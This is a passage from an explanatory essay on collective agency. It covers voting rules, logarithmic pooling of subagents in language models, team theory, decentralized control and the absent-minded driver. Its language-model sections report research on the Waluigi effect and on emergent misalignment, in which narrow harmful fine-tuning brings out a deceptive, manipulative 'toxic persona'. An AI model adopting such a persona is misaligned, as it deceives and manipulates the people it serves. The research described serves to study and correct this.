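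Under median voting, the country chooses the middle ideal, 5. A campaign that persuades the third citizen to accept 6 instead of 9 doesn't change that choice, though it would lower the average to 4.33. If the campaign persuades the second citizen to want 1 instead of 5, the country's choice falls to 2, the first citizen's ideal. The country always acts like one of its citizens, but which one can change, so its choices need not fit a single utility function. The 88.6 percent reduction is therefore more informative than the result for Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting. Median voting also avoids the judges' predicament here because the citizens vote on one number and can be ordered from low to high by their ideals.

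A campaigner needs to consider a country's individual voters, whether its choices are better predicted by describing it as one agent or as several. Under median voting, she should concentrate on people whose change of view could move the median, while under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule any citizen she persuades makes a difference.

Under the third rule, the country picks a citizen at random and follows that citizen's utility function, so it will choose 2, 5 or 9. The best single guess is 5, which misses by 2.33 on average even if the forecaster knows every citizen's views. In the simulation, the ratio a/b could be more than three times as high for one citizen as for another in the same country. The changes lowered a, which started between 0.35 and 0.65, by at most 0.1. Which citizen was picked therefore mattered far more than the changes did, and even the baseline error was nearly four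 times as large as under the other rules. The network probably did worse than the baseline because it learned from chance differences among its 1,000 examples.

Despite this poor result, each country behaves exactly like a single agent once the five dictators are known, because its dictator has a utility function of the assumed form. The result is poor because the citizens' preferences can't be used to predict which citizen will rule. A model that gave each country a randomly drawn utility function could reproduce the range of outcomes, but not the result of a particular draw.

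### What the country's utility function leaves untested

Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that their formula for a country's utility is guaranteed to hold only under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting. They also assume that changing citizens' preferences affects α but not δ.

The accuracy of the predictions does little to test these assumptions. Rearranging the formula for a country's choice gives:

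α = 2(q + δQ)

For any pollution levels, some set of α's will produce them. For example, if two countries with δ = 0.5 pollute 3 and 1, their α's must be 10 and 6, and reversing the pollution levels reverses the α's. The network receives the changes for all 1,000 citizens and can output any α for each country. It could therefore fit countries that pursued no goal, provided their pollution depended on citizens' preferences in a way the network could learn.

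The baseline is also easy to beat because it ignores the changes in preferences. A stronger baseline would be a network that predicts pollution directly from those changes, without utility functions. If it did equally well, treating countries as agents would explain little of the success under median voting.

A stricter version of the simple model would let each country's α depend only on its own citizens. A change of opinion abroad could then affect a country only through the total, as the formula requires. An experimenter could also fix one country's pollution at a level it would never choose and check whether the other four respond as their estimated utilities predict. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using such models to study how one country would react to another's policy, and a wrong utility function would be much easier to detect in that kind of test.

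## One language model described as several agents

In the pollution simulation, citizens and countries both have utility functions, so the five countries could vote as members of a larger union. Courts can't be nested this way, because a court's judges produce a ruling, which can't be a member of another court. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit asks for a theory in which wholes and parts are the same kind of mathematical object. He rejects theories in which agents vote and the result is a contract, since a contract isn't an agent. He also wants the theory to represent goals and to describe conflict between levels, such as when a whole gains agency at the expense of its parts.

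Kulveit thinks AI systems may contain parts that track different objectives, such as being helpful and being harmless. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) offer a theory of such parts in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* and apply it to language models, which are programs that read text and give a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

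### Probabilities as goals

In this theory, an agent is a probability distribution over outcomes, which for a language model are the possible next tokens. If outcome o happens, agent i's welfare is log Pᵢ(o), the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to o, measured in nats. An agent that gives one outcome a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1 has a welfare of −0.11 if the first happens and −2.30 if the second does.

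The idea of treating a prediction as a goal comes from active inference, a theory on which organisms predict the observations they want and then act to make those predictions true. Lee and colleagues choose the logarithm because developers train language models to maximise the log probability of their training text. However, a prediction need not be a goal. A model trained on detective stories will often predict a murder, and it would be odd to conclude that the model wants one. Readers who don't accept treating predictions as goals can still take the theorems as results about how probability distributions combine.

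The whole is a weighted geometric mean of its parts, called a logarithmic pool:

P(o) = (1/Z) · P₁(o)^β₁ · P₂(o)^β₂ · … · Pₙ(o)^βₙ

The weights β are not negative and add up to 1, and Z rescales the results so that the probabilities also add up to 1. For two parts with equal weights, the pooled probability of each outcome is the square root of the product of their probabilities, rescaled. The pool is also a probability distribution, so it can be a part of something larger, as Kulveit requires.

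Language models already do something equivalent in their last layer. This layer gives each token a score z(o), and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(o) = e^z(o) / Σ e^z(o′)

Suppose each score is a weighted sum of scores from several parts, such as z = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ for two parts. Then e^z equals (e^z₁)^β₁ · (e^z₂)^β₂. The first part's softmax probabilities are proportional to e^z₁ and the second's to e^z₂, so adding the weighted scores multiplies the parts' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. This is logarithmic pooling, so any way of writing the final scores as a weighted sum describes the model as a pool of agents.

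### Can every part benefit?

Lee and colleagues ask whether the parts are better off together. A part's gain is its expected welfare when the pool determines what happens, minus its expected welfare when its own distribution does:

Gainᵢ = Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o)

With only two outcomes, the parts can't all benefit. If part i gives the first outcome a probability of xᵢ and the pool gives it x, the formula reduces to:

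Gainᵢ = (x − xᵢ) · log(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ))

A part that favours the first outcome gains only if the pool favours it more strongly than the part does. But the pool is a geometric mean, which always lies between the values it combines. If two parts assign the first outcome probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the pool assigns it 0.79, so the first part gains and the second loses. If they assign it 0.1 and 0.9, the pool assigns it 0.5 and both lose.

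Linear pooling, which averages the probabilities themselves, fails with any number of outcomes. It amounts to making one part a random dictator, as in the voting simulation. The reason it fails is easiest to see from another form of the gain:

Gainᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ)

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and KL measures how far the pool is from the part. Because KL is never negative, a part can gain only if the pool has lower entropy than the part. A linear average of different distributions has higher entropy than the weighted average of their entropies, so the weighted average of the gains is negative and at least one part must lose.

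Logarithmic pooling can benefit every part if there are at least three outcomes. In the proof, all the parts are almost certain of the same outcome, and each gives a small probability to a different second outcome. The other parts give that second outcome a far smaller probability, so pooling nearly eliminates it. This makes the shared outcome even more likely, which benefits every part.

Some sets of parts can't be pooled to every part's benefit, whatever their weights. Suppose three parts each assign 98 percent probability to a different outcome and 1 percent to each of the other two. A part benefits only if the pool gives its favourite outcome a probability above 98 percent, and only one outcome can have a probability that high.

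### How much the parts must already agree

In a small example of where the gains come from, two parts with equal weights disagree about the first two outcomes but agree about the third.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First part | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Second part | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.918 |
| Linear pool | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

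To form the logarithmic pool, we take the square root of the product of the two parts' probabilities for each outcome, then divide by the total. For outcomes 1 and 2, the square root of 0.08 × 0.02 is 0.04. Outcome 3 stays at 0.90, so the total is 0.98. Under this pool, the first part's expected welfare rises from −0.375 to −0.360, a gain of about 0.016 nats (calculated from unrounded values), and by symmetry the second part gains as much. Under the linear pool, each part loses about 0.042 nats.

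Outcome 1, which only the first part prefers, becomes half as likely. About half of the probability it loses goes to outcome 2, and the first part loses 0.029 nats from that shift. The rest goes to outcome 3, from which the first part gains 0.044 nats. Both parts get a worse result on the question that divides them in exchange for a higher probability of outcome 3, which they already agreed on.

The parts have to agree a great deal to gain by joining. If they keep their four-to-one disagreement about the first two outcomes but both give outcome 3 only 50 percent, their distributions are (0.40, 0.10, 0.50) and (0.10, 0.40, 0.50), and each loses about 0.16 nats by joining. They gain only when both give outcome 3 more than about 82 percent. Other distributions have other thresholds, but the existence theorem is not evidence that parts with seriously opposed goals can usually find a bargain that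 suits them all.

The gain also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. If we merge outcomes 1 and 2 into "anything else", both parts assign probabilities of (0.10, 0.90), so the pool does too, and neither part gains. With three outcomes, the pool gives outcome 3 a probability of 91.8 percent, although both parts give it 90 percent. As with the court's ruling on liability, the group's answer to one question depends on its members' answers to others.

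### Too many ways to divide a whole

Lee and colleagues also prove that any agent that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of different subagents. They intend this to fit the idea that a person has countless overlapping desires. If an agent with distribution P is split into two equally weighted subagents, the first can have almost any distribution Q, and the second has a distribution proportional to P²/Q. The product of the two is proportional to P², and taking the square root and normalizing gives P.

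One could object that if a model can always be split, finding a split reveals nothing about what is inside it. The pool in the example, (0.041, 0.041, 0.918), came from two parts that both gained. Pooling an agent that chooses uniformly at random with one that gives outcome 3 a probability of 99.6 percent produces the same result. Someone who sees only the pool's choices can't tell which pair produced them.

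Requiring every part to gain excludes the second pair, since the nearly certain agent loses, but it leaves infinitely many others. The distributions (0.116, 0.013, 0.871) and (0.013, 0.116, 0.871) produce the same pool, and each gains 0.034 nats, more than the original parts did. Lee and colleagues prove that parts which differ only slightly from the whole can't all gain, which they take to rule out trivial splits. But their theorem has an exception for parts whose differences from the whole are uncorrelated with the whole's log probabilities, and this example falls under it. Even (0.045, 0.037, 0.918) and the same distribution with its first two probabilities swapped produce the same pool, with a tiny gain for each.

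Whether every part gains can also depend on how finely we divide the whole. We can split the first part of the original pair into two subagents, one that chooses at random and one that gives outcome 3 a probability of 99.2 percent. The whole behaves the same and the first part still gains 0.016 nats, but the second subagent loses 0.47 nats. Lee and colleagues compare this to a person who benefits from joining a productive group although their desire for sleep does not.

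A reader's review of Kulveit's post proposes a more selective definition, which attributes intent to a decision only if it is the single best one under some beliefs and some utility function. Suppose two players can each show heads, show tails or flip a coin. Flipping can be the best choice for each player separately, if each believes that the other's move depends on their own. But two coin flips can't be the single best choice for the pair, because their expected utility is an average over four fixed combinations, and an average can't exceed the best of them. This definition therefore attributes intent to each player but not to the pair. Lee and colleagues would count the pair's even spread over the four combinations as an agent.

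The different splits make different predictions only if someone can change one part without changing the others. Jørgensen's test for collective agency depends on such interventions, but the pooling theorems give no method for carrying them out. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the parts in their theory need not correspond to any identifiable circuit or persona in a trained model.

### Luigi and Waluigi

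Lee and colleagues' best-known application concerns personas, the characters a language model can adopt. The "Waluigi effect" is the claim that training a model to be helpful can make it easier to bring out the opposite character. It is named after Waluigi, the hostile counterpart of the friendly video game character Luigi. Lee and colleagues call the effect an empirical phenomenon, but the sources they cite for it are two forum pages and a newsletter.

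Their explanation treats the personas as parts with fixed distributions and changes only the weights. For small changes Δβ:

log P′(o) − log P(o) ≈ Σ Δβᵢ · vᵢ(o)

Here P′ is the new pool, and vᵢ(o) is part i's log probability for o minus its average under P, so it shows which outcomes the part favours. If Luigi's weight rises while the whole barely changes, some other change in the weights has to cancel Luigi's added influence.

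Each part's leaning can be reduced to one number: +1 for Luigi, +1 for a second friendly part, 0 for a neutral part and −1 for Waluigi. When Luigi's weight rises by 0.1, the whole stays the same if Waluigi also gains 0.1 and the neutral part loses 0.2. It also stays the same if the second friendly part loses 0.1 and Waluigi's weight doesn't change. The general theorem allows both cases, so it doesn't imply that Waluigi's weight always grows.

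Lee and colleagues derive a stronger conclusion for a special case, in which Waluigi is the only hostile part and no other part loses weight. This case can't occur as stated, because the weights must add up to 1. If Luigi gains weight and no other part loses any, Waluigi must lose some. The conclusion does hold if neutral parts can lose weight, as in the first option above.

The assumption that the whole barely changes matters even more. It has some basis in practice, because developers often penalise a model during training for moving far from its earlier behaviour. But they train a model to be helpful in order to change its behaviour, and if it changes enough, nothing has to offset Luigi.

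In a second theorem, Lee and colleagues show that a training strategy of bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces the probability of bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone, for the same small amount of change. The theorem covers distributions near P, and they describe the whole analysis as a theoretical baseline. A developer would want to see the strategy work on a real model before deliberately bringing out a hostile persona.

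### Looking for personas in trained networks

Experiments on emergent misalignment provide some evidence that personas are more than a convenient way to divide up a distribution. Emergent misalignment occurs when a developer trains a model further on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, and the model starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces this to features (patterns in the model's internal activity), especially one that represents a "toxic persona". Researchers can make a model behave worse by strengthening this feature, or better by weakening it. A little further training on harmless data can also reverse the misalignment, even if the data is unrelated to the harmful task.

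In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Harmful training strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant. By changing one feature at a time, they made well-behaved models give misaligned responses up to 62 percent of the time and returned misaligned models to nearly normal behavior. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

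The pooling theorems involve no interventions like these on a supposed part. But a researcher who looks for a villainous persona in a model that already behaves like a villain may just be redescribing its behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by identifying persona directions in the model's activity before training any misaligned model, and it compares their effects with those of random directions. This comparison answers part of the objection about arbitrary splits, because an arbitrary division should do no better than a random one.

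None of this establishes the Waluigi theorem, which concerns a villain that rises along with its friendly counterpart. In Vetter's experiments, the villain features rose as the assistant features fell. To test the theorem directly, researchers could train a model towards kindness while strictly limiting how much its overall behaviour could change. They would choose the hostile features in advance and check whether these grew more than random ones.

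The theorem also assumes that training changes the weight given to each persona but leaves the personas intact. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers the possibility that harmful training instead damages the model's ability to keep its personas distinct. To separate the two explanations, it proposes training a model on harmful data while also training it to answer questionnaires in each persona's voice as the original model did. If the assistant still became harmful while the personas stayed distinct, a change in the personas' weights alone could explain the harm.

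### Voices in a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and these chains can read like an argument between several people. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, collected chains from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on 8,262 problems. They used another language model as a judge to count the perspectives in each chain and describe their personalities and expertise. Questions followed by answers, and shifts in perspective, were much more common in the reasoning models' text than in ordinary models' text, even when Kim and colleagues controlled for length. In one chemistry problem, the judge identified five perspectives, including a critical one that rechecked assumptions.

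The researchers tested the judging model on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its counts correlated strongly with the real number of speakers (0.86), and it assigned 82 percent of the words to the right speaker when there were two speakers and 69 percent when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so this test doesn't show how often the judging model would find several voices in a text by one person.

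Kim and colleagues also tested whether the conversational style helps. They gave number puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, to a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. One feature in this model is active on expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". Strengthening this feature raised the model's accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and reversing it lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent. Strengthening it also led the model to check its results and abandon failed approaches more often, so the improvement may come partly from these habits, which a single careful thinker could also have.

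In another experiment, they trained small models on solutions to the same problems written either as dialogues or as monologues, then rewarded the models for correct answers and the right format. After 40 steps of training with rewards, a model trained on dialogues solved about 38 percent of the puzzles, compared with 28 percent for one trained on monologues. With a different base model, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 percent. Dialogue seems to help these models learn, at least on simple tasks.

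None of these results requires the voices to be agents. A novelist can learn something by writing an argument between two characters. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the model contains a group or is one mind imagining a group. Either way, the text can count as deliberation in Sourbut's scheme, because the model proposes several approaches, compares them and then answers.

The voices also take turns, whereas all the parts of a logarithmic pool influence every token at once. A model could produce each turn with the same parts and the same weights. When Kim and colleagues rewarded a model without first training it on dialogues, it increasingly questioned itself and set approaches against each other, but it rarely combined them. They concluded that the approaches were competing, which is closer to the arbitration between a rat's habits and plans than to a compromise that benefits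 every part.

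## A team that shares a plan but not its observations

The members of a team all want the same thing, unlike the citizens of a voting country and perhaps the personas of a language model. They can still do worse than a single agent, because each may know something that the others don't. A small game shows how much worse they can do.

Two controllers each see an independent random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each then chooses 0 or 1 without learning the other's bit or choice. They win if their choices differ when both bits are 1 and match otherwise.

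| First bit | Second bit | To win, the choices must |
|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 0 | match |
| 0 | 1 | match |
| 1 | 0 | match |
| 1 | 1 | differ |

A single controller that saw both bits and made both choices could always win by choosing 1 and 0 when both bits are 1, and 0 and 0 otherwise.

Two controllers can agree on a plan beforehand, but each must choose using only its own bit. This gives each controller four possible rules: always choose 0, always choose 1, copy the bit or reverse it. That makes 16 possible pairs of rules. If both controllers always choose 0, they win three-quarters of the time, losing only when both bits are 1.

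No pair of rules does better. Let a₀ and a₁ be the first member's choices after seeing 0 and 1, and b₀ and b₁ the second member's. To win every time, they would need:

a₀ = b₀, a₀ = b₁, a₁ = b₀, a₁ ≠ b₁

The first three conditions make all four choices equal, which contradicts the last. Tossing coins doesn't help, because a random plan only averages the results of the 16 pairs.

The single controller can answer each of the four pairs of bits with any of four pairs of choices, which gives it 256 possible plans, 16 of which always win. The team can carry out only 16 of the 256 plans, and none of those always wins.

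Now suppose someone announces the first bit. The second member then knows both bits and can choose 1 only when both are 1, while the first member always chooses 0. They win every time, although the first member has learned nothing.

### Team theory

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner founded the study of such groups, which they called teams, with organisations in mind. In the version that Varaiya (1972), in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, sets out, the world is in some state s, and the members agree on its probability p(s). Member i observes ηᵢ(s), which is some part or consequence of the state, and applies a rule δᵢ to that observation. All members share one utility function u, so the team's expected utility is:

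Σ p(s) · u(s, δ₁(η₁(s)), …, δₙ(ηₙ(s)))

In the game, s is the pair of bits, η₁ picks out the first bit, and u is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

This formula can be used to value information. The best rules give an expected utility of 3/4 when the bits are private and 1 with the announcement, so if a win paid $100, the team should be willing to pay up to $25 per round for the announcement. But its value depends on the goal. If the members won by making their choices differ exactly when the first bit is 1, the first member could copy that bit and the second could always choose 0, so the announcement would be worth nothing. Varaiya therefore suggests asking when one way of distributing information is better than another whatever the team's goal.

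Team members who look for good rules by improving one rule at a time could get stuck, like the pair in the coordination example, who can settle on 0 and 0 although 1 and 1 would earn them twice as much. Varaiya notes that this can't happen in a team with finitely many states if its utility function is suitably smooth and curved. The coordination example doesn't meet that condition because a choice between 0 and 1 isn't smooth.

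Teams become harder to analyse when one member's action affects what another observes. Suppose the second member sees the first member's choice but not her bit. The first member can copy her bit, and the second can choose 1 only if she chose 1 and his own bit is 0. They always win, because he can infer her bit from her choice.

An action in such a team can therefore be useful both for its direct effect and for the information it carries. Varaiya describes a consequence for teams in which uncertainty follows a bell curve, observations are linear and the utility function is quadratic. Linear rules can be optimal if the members act at the same time, but the best rules may be nonlinear if members act in turn and affect each other's observations. Linear rules are enough again if each member knows everything observed by the members whose actions affect what it sees.

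### A coordinator who sees only what everyone knows

A team can also be described exactly as a single agent that chooses rules for its members to follow. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) consider controllers that act repeatedly and put some of what they see and do into a shared memory. They imagine a coordinator that can read this memory but can't see anyone's private information. A member's best action may depend on something only that member knows, so the coordinator gives each member a rule for choosing an action based on its private information.

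In the game with the announcement, the coordinator sees the first bit. If the bit is 0, it tells both members to choose 0. If the bit is 1, it tells the first member to choose 0 and the second to copy the second bit. The team then always wins. Without the announcement, the coordinator sees nothing and has to pick one of the same 16 pairs of rules.

When the team acts many times, each round has four steps:

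1. The coordinator starts with a belief, which gives a probability to every combination of the system's state and the members' private information.
2. It uses this belief to choose a rule for each member.
3. The members apply their rules, act, and add some new information to the shared memory.
4. The coordinator updates its belief.

The update is Bayes' rule:

new belief(s) ∝ Σ belief(s′) · P(s, z | s′, γ)

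Here s′ is the old combination of state and private information, s is the new one, z is the newly shared information, and γ is the set of rules the coordinator gave out. The sum runs over every s′, and ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, work through an example in which two devices share a communication channel and each can store one packet of data. In the version used here, a new packet arrives at each device with probability 0.3 per step and is lost if the store is full. A transmission succeeds if only one device transmits and the channel is idle. Each success adds 1 to the reward, and each attempt subtracts 0.3. The channel is either idle or busy, and it stays in the same state from one step to the next with probability 0.75.

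Neither device can observe whether the other has a packet. Both observe which devices transmitted in the last step and, if any did, whether the channel was busy. The coordinator can give each device one of two rules: transmit if it has a packet, or stay silent. It tracks the probabilities that the first device has a packet, that the second does, and that the channel is busy.

Suppose the coordinator assigns a probability of 0.51 to each device having a packet, and lets only the first device transmit. If the first device stays silent, it had no packet, and if it transmits successfully, its store is now empty. Either way, the probability that it has a packet in the next step is 0.3, the chance of a new arrival. If it transmits while the channel is busy, it still has the packet, so the probability is 1. In all three cases, the probability for the second device rises to 1 − 0.49 × 0.7, or about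 0.66.

The first device's silence is informative only because both devices have access to the rule it was following. The second device's silence doesn't indicate whether it had a packet, because it would have been silent either way.

For these numbers, the best plan usually gives the turn to the device that is more likely to have a packet. But neither device should transmit just after one has found the channel busy, because the channel would be idle with probability only 0.25, and an attempt would bring an average reward of 0.25 against a penalty of 0.3. One step later the probability is 0.375, so trying again is worthwhile. The devices never collide under this plan, although neither reports what it has stored. If they are equally likely to have a packet, either can take the turn, but they must have agreed in advance which one will.

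The coordinator does not have to exist, because its calculations use only information that every member has. Each member can do them separately and get the same answer. Nayyar and colleagues prove that every plan available to the team corresponds to a plan for the coordinator with the same expected cost, and vice versa. The team can then be described as one agent, the coordinator, which observes the information all members share and whose actions are rules for the members to follow.

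The method also reduces what members have to remember, because each can act as well as possible using only its private information and the coordinator's current belief, without the full history of the shared memory. We couldn't establish this by considering one member at a time, because if a partner's rule used the whole history, a member might need that history too to predict the partner.

The coordinator can also consider each possible value of the common information separately, which leaves fewer combinations to compare. Suppose two controllers both see one shared bit, and each also sees a private bit before choosing between two actions. Each has 16 possible plans, which makes 256 pairs. Once the shared bit is fixed, each controller only needs a rule for choosing an action from its private bit. The coordinator therefore compares 16 pairs of rules when the shared bit is 0 and another 16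 when it is 1, for a total of 32.

### Why good plans are hard to compute

The savings are smaller when members know a lot that they haven't shared. A member that has seen n private bits might have seen any of 2ⁿ things, and a rule for choosing between two actions must specify an action for each. Three private bits give 8 possibilities and 256 rules, while five give 32 possibilities and more than 4 billion rules. The coordinator has to compare combinations of these rules, whereas a single controller compares only actions.

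Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that this difficulty is not limited to one method. They study how hard it is to decide whether any plan can earn at least a given reward within a limited number of steps.

| Who is in control | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| One controller that sees the full state | P-complete |
| One controller that sees part of it | PSPACE-complete |
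| Two or more controllers that each see different parts | NEXP-complete |

Computers can solve the problems in the first row in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that the problems in the second row take longer, but nobody has proved it. Known exact methods for them need exponential time. The problems in the third row provably take longer than polynomial time, and probably need doubly exponential time in the worst case.

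The proof for two controllers uses a puzzle about covering a square grid with tiles. Only some types of tile may go next to each other, and a particular type has to go in the top left corner. Each controller sees a random position on the grid and names a type of tile for it, without knowing the other's position. They lose a point if they name different types for the same position, name the wrong type for the corner, or name types for neighbouring positions when those types may not go next to each other.

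One controller that saw both positions could choose two suitable tiles without planning ahead. Separate controllers have to be ready for every pair of positions, so they can be sure of losing nothing only if they both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid. Describing a position takes few bits even when the grid is huge. On a 1,024 by 1,024 grid, each controller receives 20 bits, but their plan has to cover more than a million squares. Deciding whether a perfect plan exists is as hard as deciding whether a valid tiling exists.

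The coordinator method doesn't avoid this problem. The controllers in the puzzle share no observations, so the coordinator would have to choose among entire tilings. Describing the team as one agent makes the problem simpler to state but gives that agent an enormous number of possible actions.

The theorem is about worst cases. In the radio example, each device has only one private bit, and the coordinator compares only four pairs of rules at each step.

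Varaiya had already concluded in 1972 that a designer would choose a team only if physical or institutional limits required one, because finding the best rules seemed to take much more computation for a team than for a single controller. But he also describes a system in which separate controllers have an advantage. To make distant oscillators run at the same frequency, an engineer can have them all follow one master clock, or have each follow an average of the frequencies it receives from some of the others. With averaging, if a link breaks, the oscillators in each connected group still stay synchronised with one another.

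### The team as one player who forgets

We can also turn the bit game into a problem for one person. She sees the first bit, makes a choice, and forgets both. Later she sees the second bit and chooses again. She has the same 16 plans as the team, so she can win at most three-quarters of the time. Writing down the first bit would help her as much as the announcement helped the team.

In game theory, a player has imperfect recall if she loses information that she once had. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) credits a 1957 paper by Isbell with interpreting such a player as an organisation, or team, whose agents have the same interests and act on different occasions. The organisation may "forget" because its agents can't communicate, or because it has to keep their instructions simple.

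Unlike the forgetful person in the bit game, the driver in Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example doesn't know whether he is making his first choice or his second. He is at a bar, planning his drive home. The road has two exits that look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, with a payoff of 0. The second leads home, with a payoff of 4. If he drives past both, he can stay at a motel, with a payoff of 1.

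If he could tell the exits apart, he would take the second and get 4. But he has to follow the same rule at both. Always exiting gives 0 and always driving on gives 1. He can also leave the decision to chance each time, driving on with probability p:

Expected payoff = (1 − p) · 0 + p(1 − p) · 4 + p² · 1 = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this expression, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the payoff is 4/3. He should therefore drive on two-thirds of the time.

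Randomizing helps the driver because he makes a separate draw at each exit, so he sometimes passes the first and takes the second. If he tossed one coin at the bar and followed the result all night, he would make the same choice at both exits, and his expected payoff would be at most 1. Isbell showed that separate draws can beat every fixed plan only when a player may face the same decision twice without knowing it, which is why they didn't help in the bit game.

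### Should the driver change his mind?

Piccione and Rubinstein argue that the driver may want to abandon his plan as soon as he tries to carry it out. They first suppose that he can't randomise. His best plan is then to drive on at both exits, for a payoff of 1. When he reaches an exit, he knows that his plan takes him past both, so he thinks there is a 50 percent chance that this is the second. Exiting now seems to give an expected payoff of 2. But if he would exit here, he would also have exited at the first opportunity, so this must be the first exit and he should drive on, which starts the same reasoning again.

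Randomising doesn't remove the problem. Under the best plan, he reaches the first exit on every journey and the second on two-thirds of them. Out of every five arrivals at an exit, three are at the first, so he should think he is there with probability 0.6. If he could now choose a new p for the rest of the journey, his expected payoff would be:

0.6 · (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 · (4 − 3p)

The best value of p is now 1/3 instead of 2/3, which raises the expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. The driver would like to change his plan, even though he always expected to reach an exit and his preferences haven't changed.

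Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) point out in their reply, *The Forgetful Passenger*, that absent-mindedness can change probabilities without any new information. At the bar, the driver puts his chance of getting home at 2/3 × 1/3, or about 22 percent. When he is at an exit, there is a 60 percent chance that it is the first, where his chance of getting home is still 22 percent, and a 40 percent chance that it is the second, where his chance is 33 percent. His overall estimate therefore rises to about 27 percent.

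*The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) accepts that the driver has different things to consider when he plans and when he acts, but denies that this leads to an inconsistency. It argues that a driver at an exit controls only what he does there, and has to treat his behaviour at the other exit as fixed.

Suppose he plans to drive on with probability 2/3. If he drives on now and this is the first exit, he will follow the plan at the second, for an expected payoff of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. If this is the second exit, he gets 1. His two options are then worth:

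Driving on: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

Exiting: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

Neither option is better, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. The calculation that favoured 1/3 assumed that a new decision at the first exit would also change what he does at the second.

This result isn't surprising if we treat the driver as a team with one member at each exit. No member can improve on the team's best plan by changing alone, because the changed plan would then be a better plan for the team. Piccione and Rubinstein similarly find that the best plan is consistent when they treat the driver as several selves who act independently.

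But a plan can pass this test without being the best, as in the coordination example. If the first exit were worth 1, the second 0 and the motel 2, a driver who always exits would get 1 and would do worse by driving past just one exit, although always driving on would give him 2. Checking one exit at a time won't always find the best plan, so he needs to compare whole plans before he leaves the bar. In their reply, Aumann and colleagues explain why he can follow the best plan once he has made it.

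### Joining two agents into one

Team theory takes the members and their possible actions as given. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) offers a way to represent changes in who counts as the agent. A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each option the agent has and a column for each possible state of its environment. Each cell contains the resulting world. Other agents' choices belong to the environment, so redrawing the boundary between agent and environment produces a different table.

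*Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* defines an operation, the tensor product, that joins two agents into a team. If Alice can choose from a set of options A, and Bob from a set B, the team can choose any pair (a, b). An environment for the team has to turn each of Bob's choices into an environment for Alice, and each of Alice's into an environment for Bob. If g(a) is the environment that Bob faces when Alice chooses a, and h(b) the one that Alice faces when Bob chooses b, both have to lead to the same world:

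b ⋆ g(a) = a · h(b)

The symbols ⋆ and · stand for looking up a cell in Bob's table and in Alice's.

The operation can give the team powers that neither member has. Suppose Jack, Kate and Luke decide by majority vote whether to hold a party. None of them can guarantee a party alone, but Jack and Kate can as a team.

| Jack and Kate | Luke votes no | Luke votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both vote yes | party | party |
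| One votes yes | no party | party |
| Both vote no | no party | no party |

This table can't be worked out from frames that record only whether the party happens. Under another system, a coin toss decides whether the majority rules or one randomly chosen voter does. Jack's frame is the same under both systems, because in both his vote sometimes matters and sometimes doesn't, and Kate's frame is the same too. Joining these simplified frames allows for Luke deciding alone, so the team can no longer guarantee a party. To predict what a group can do, we may therefore need to know more than what each member can do alone.

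Joining two controllers combines their options but doesn't pool what they see. In the bit game, the joined controllers have a table with 16 rows, one for each pair of rules, and four columns, one for each pair of bits. No row wins in every column. After the announcement, the second controller has 16 rules instead of four, so the table has 64 rows, and some of them always win. Garrabrant and colleagues have not yet added probabilities to the framework, so it can show that the team can't guarantee a win without the announcement, but not that its best chance is three-quarters.

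The operation works only for agents that don't overlap. Joining an agent to itself would let the "team" pick two conflicting options for the same choice, and no possible world contains both.

### One robot body with a controller for each leg

Simulated robots let researchers compare the two arrangements in the same body. In theory, a central controller that receives every sensor reading and moves every joint can do at least as well as a set of leg controllers, because it could imitate them. But robots often have to learn their plans, and a central controller may take longer to find a good one.

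In *Decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning for a Distributed and Adaptive Locomotion Controller of a Hexapod Robot*, Schilling, Konen and colleagues (2020) compared separate leg controllers with a single controller for the whole body on a simulated six-legged robot. The separate controllers learned faster and walked better.

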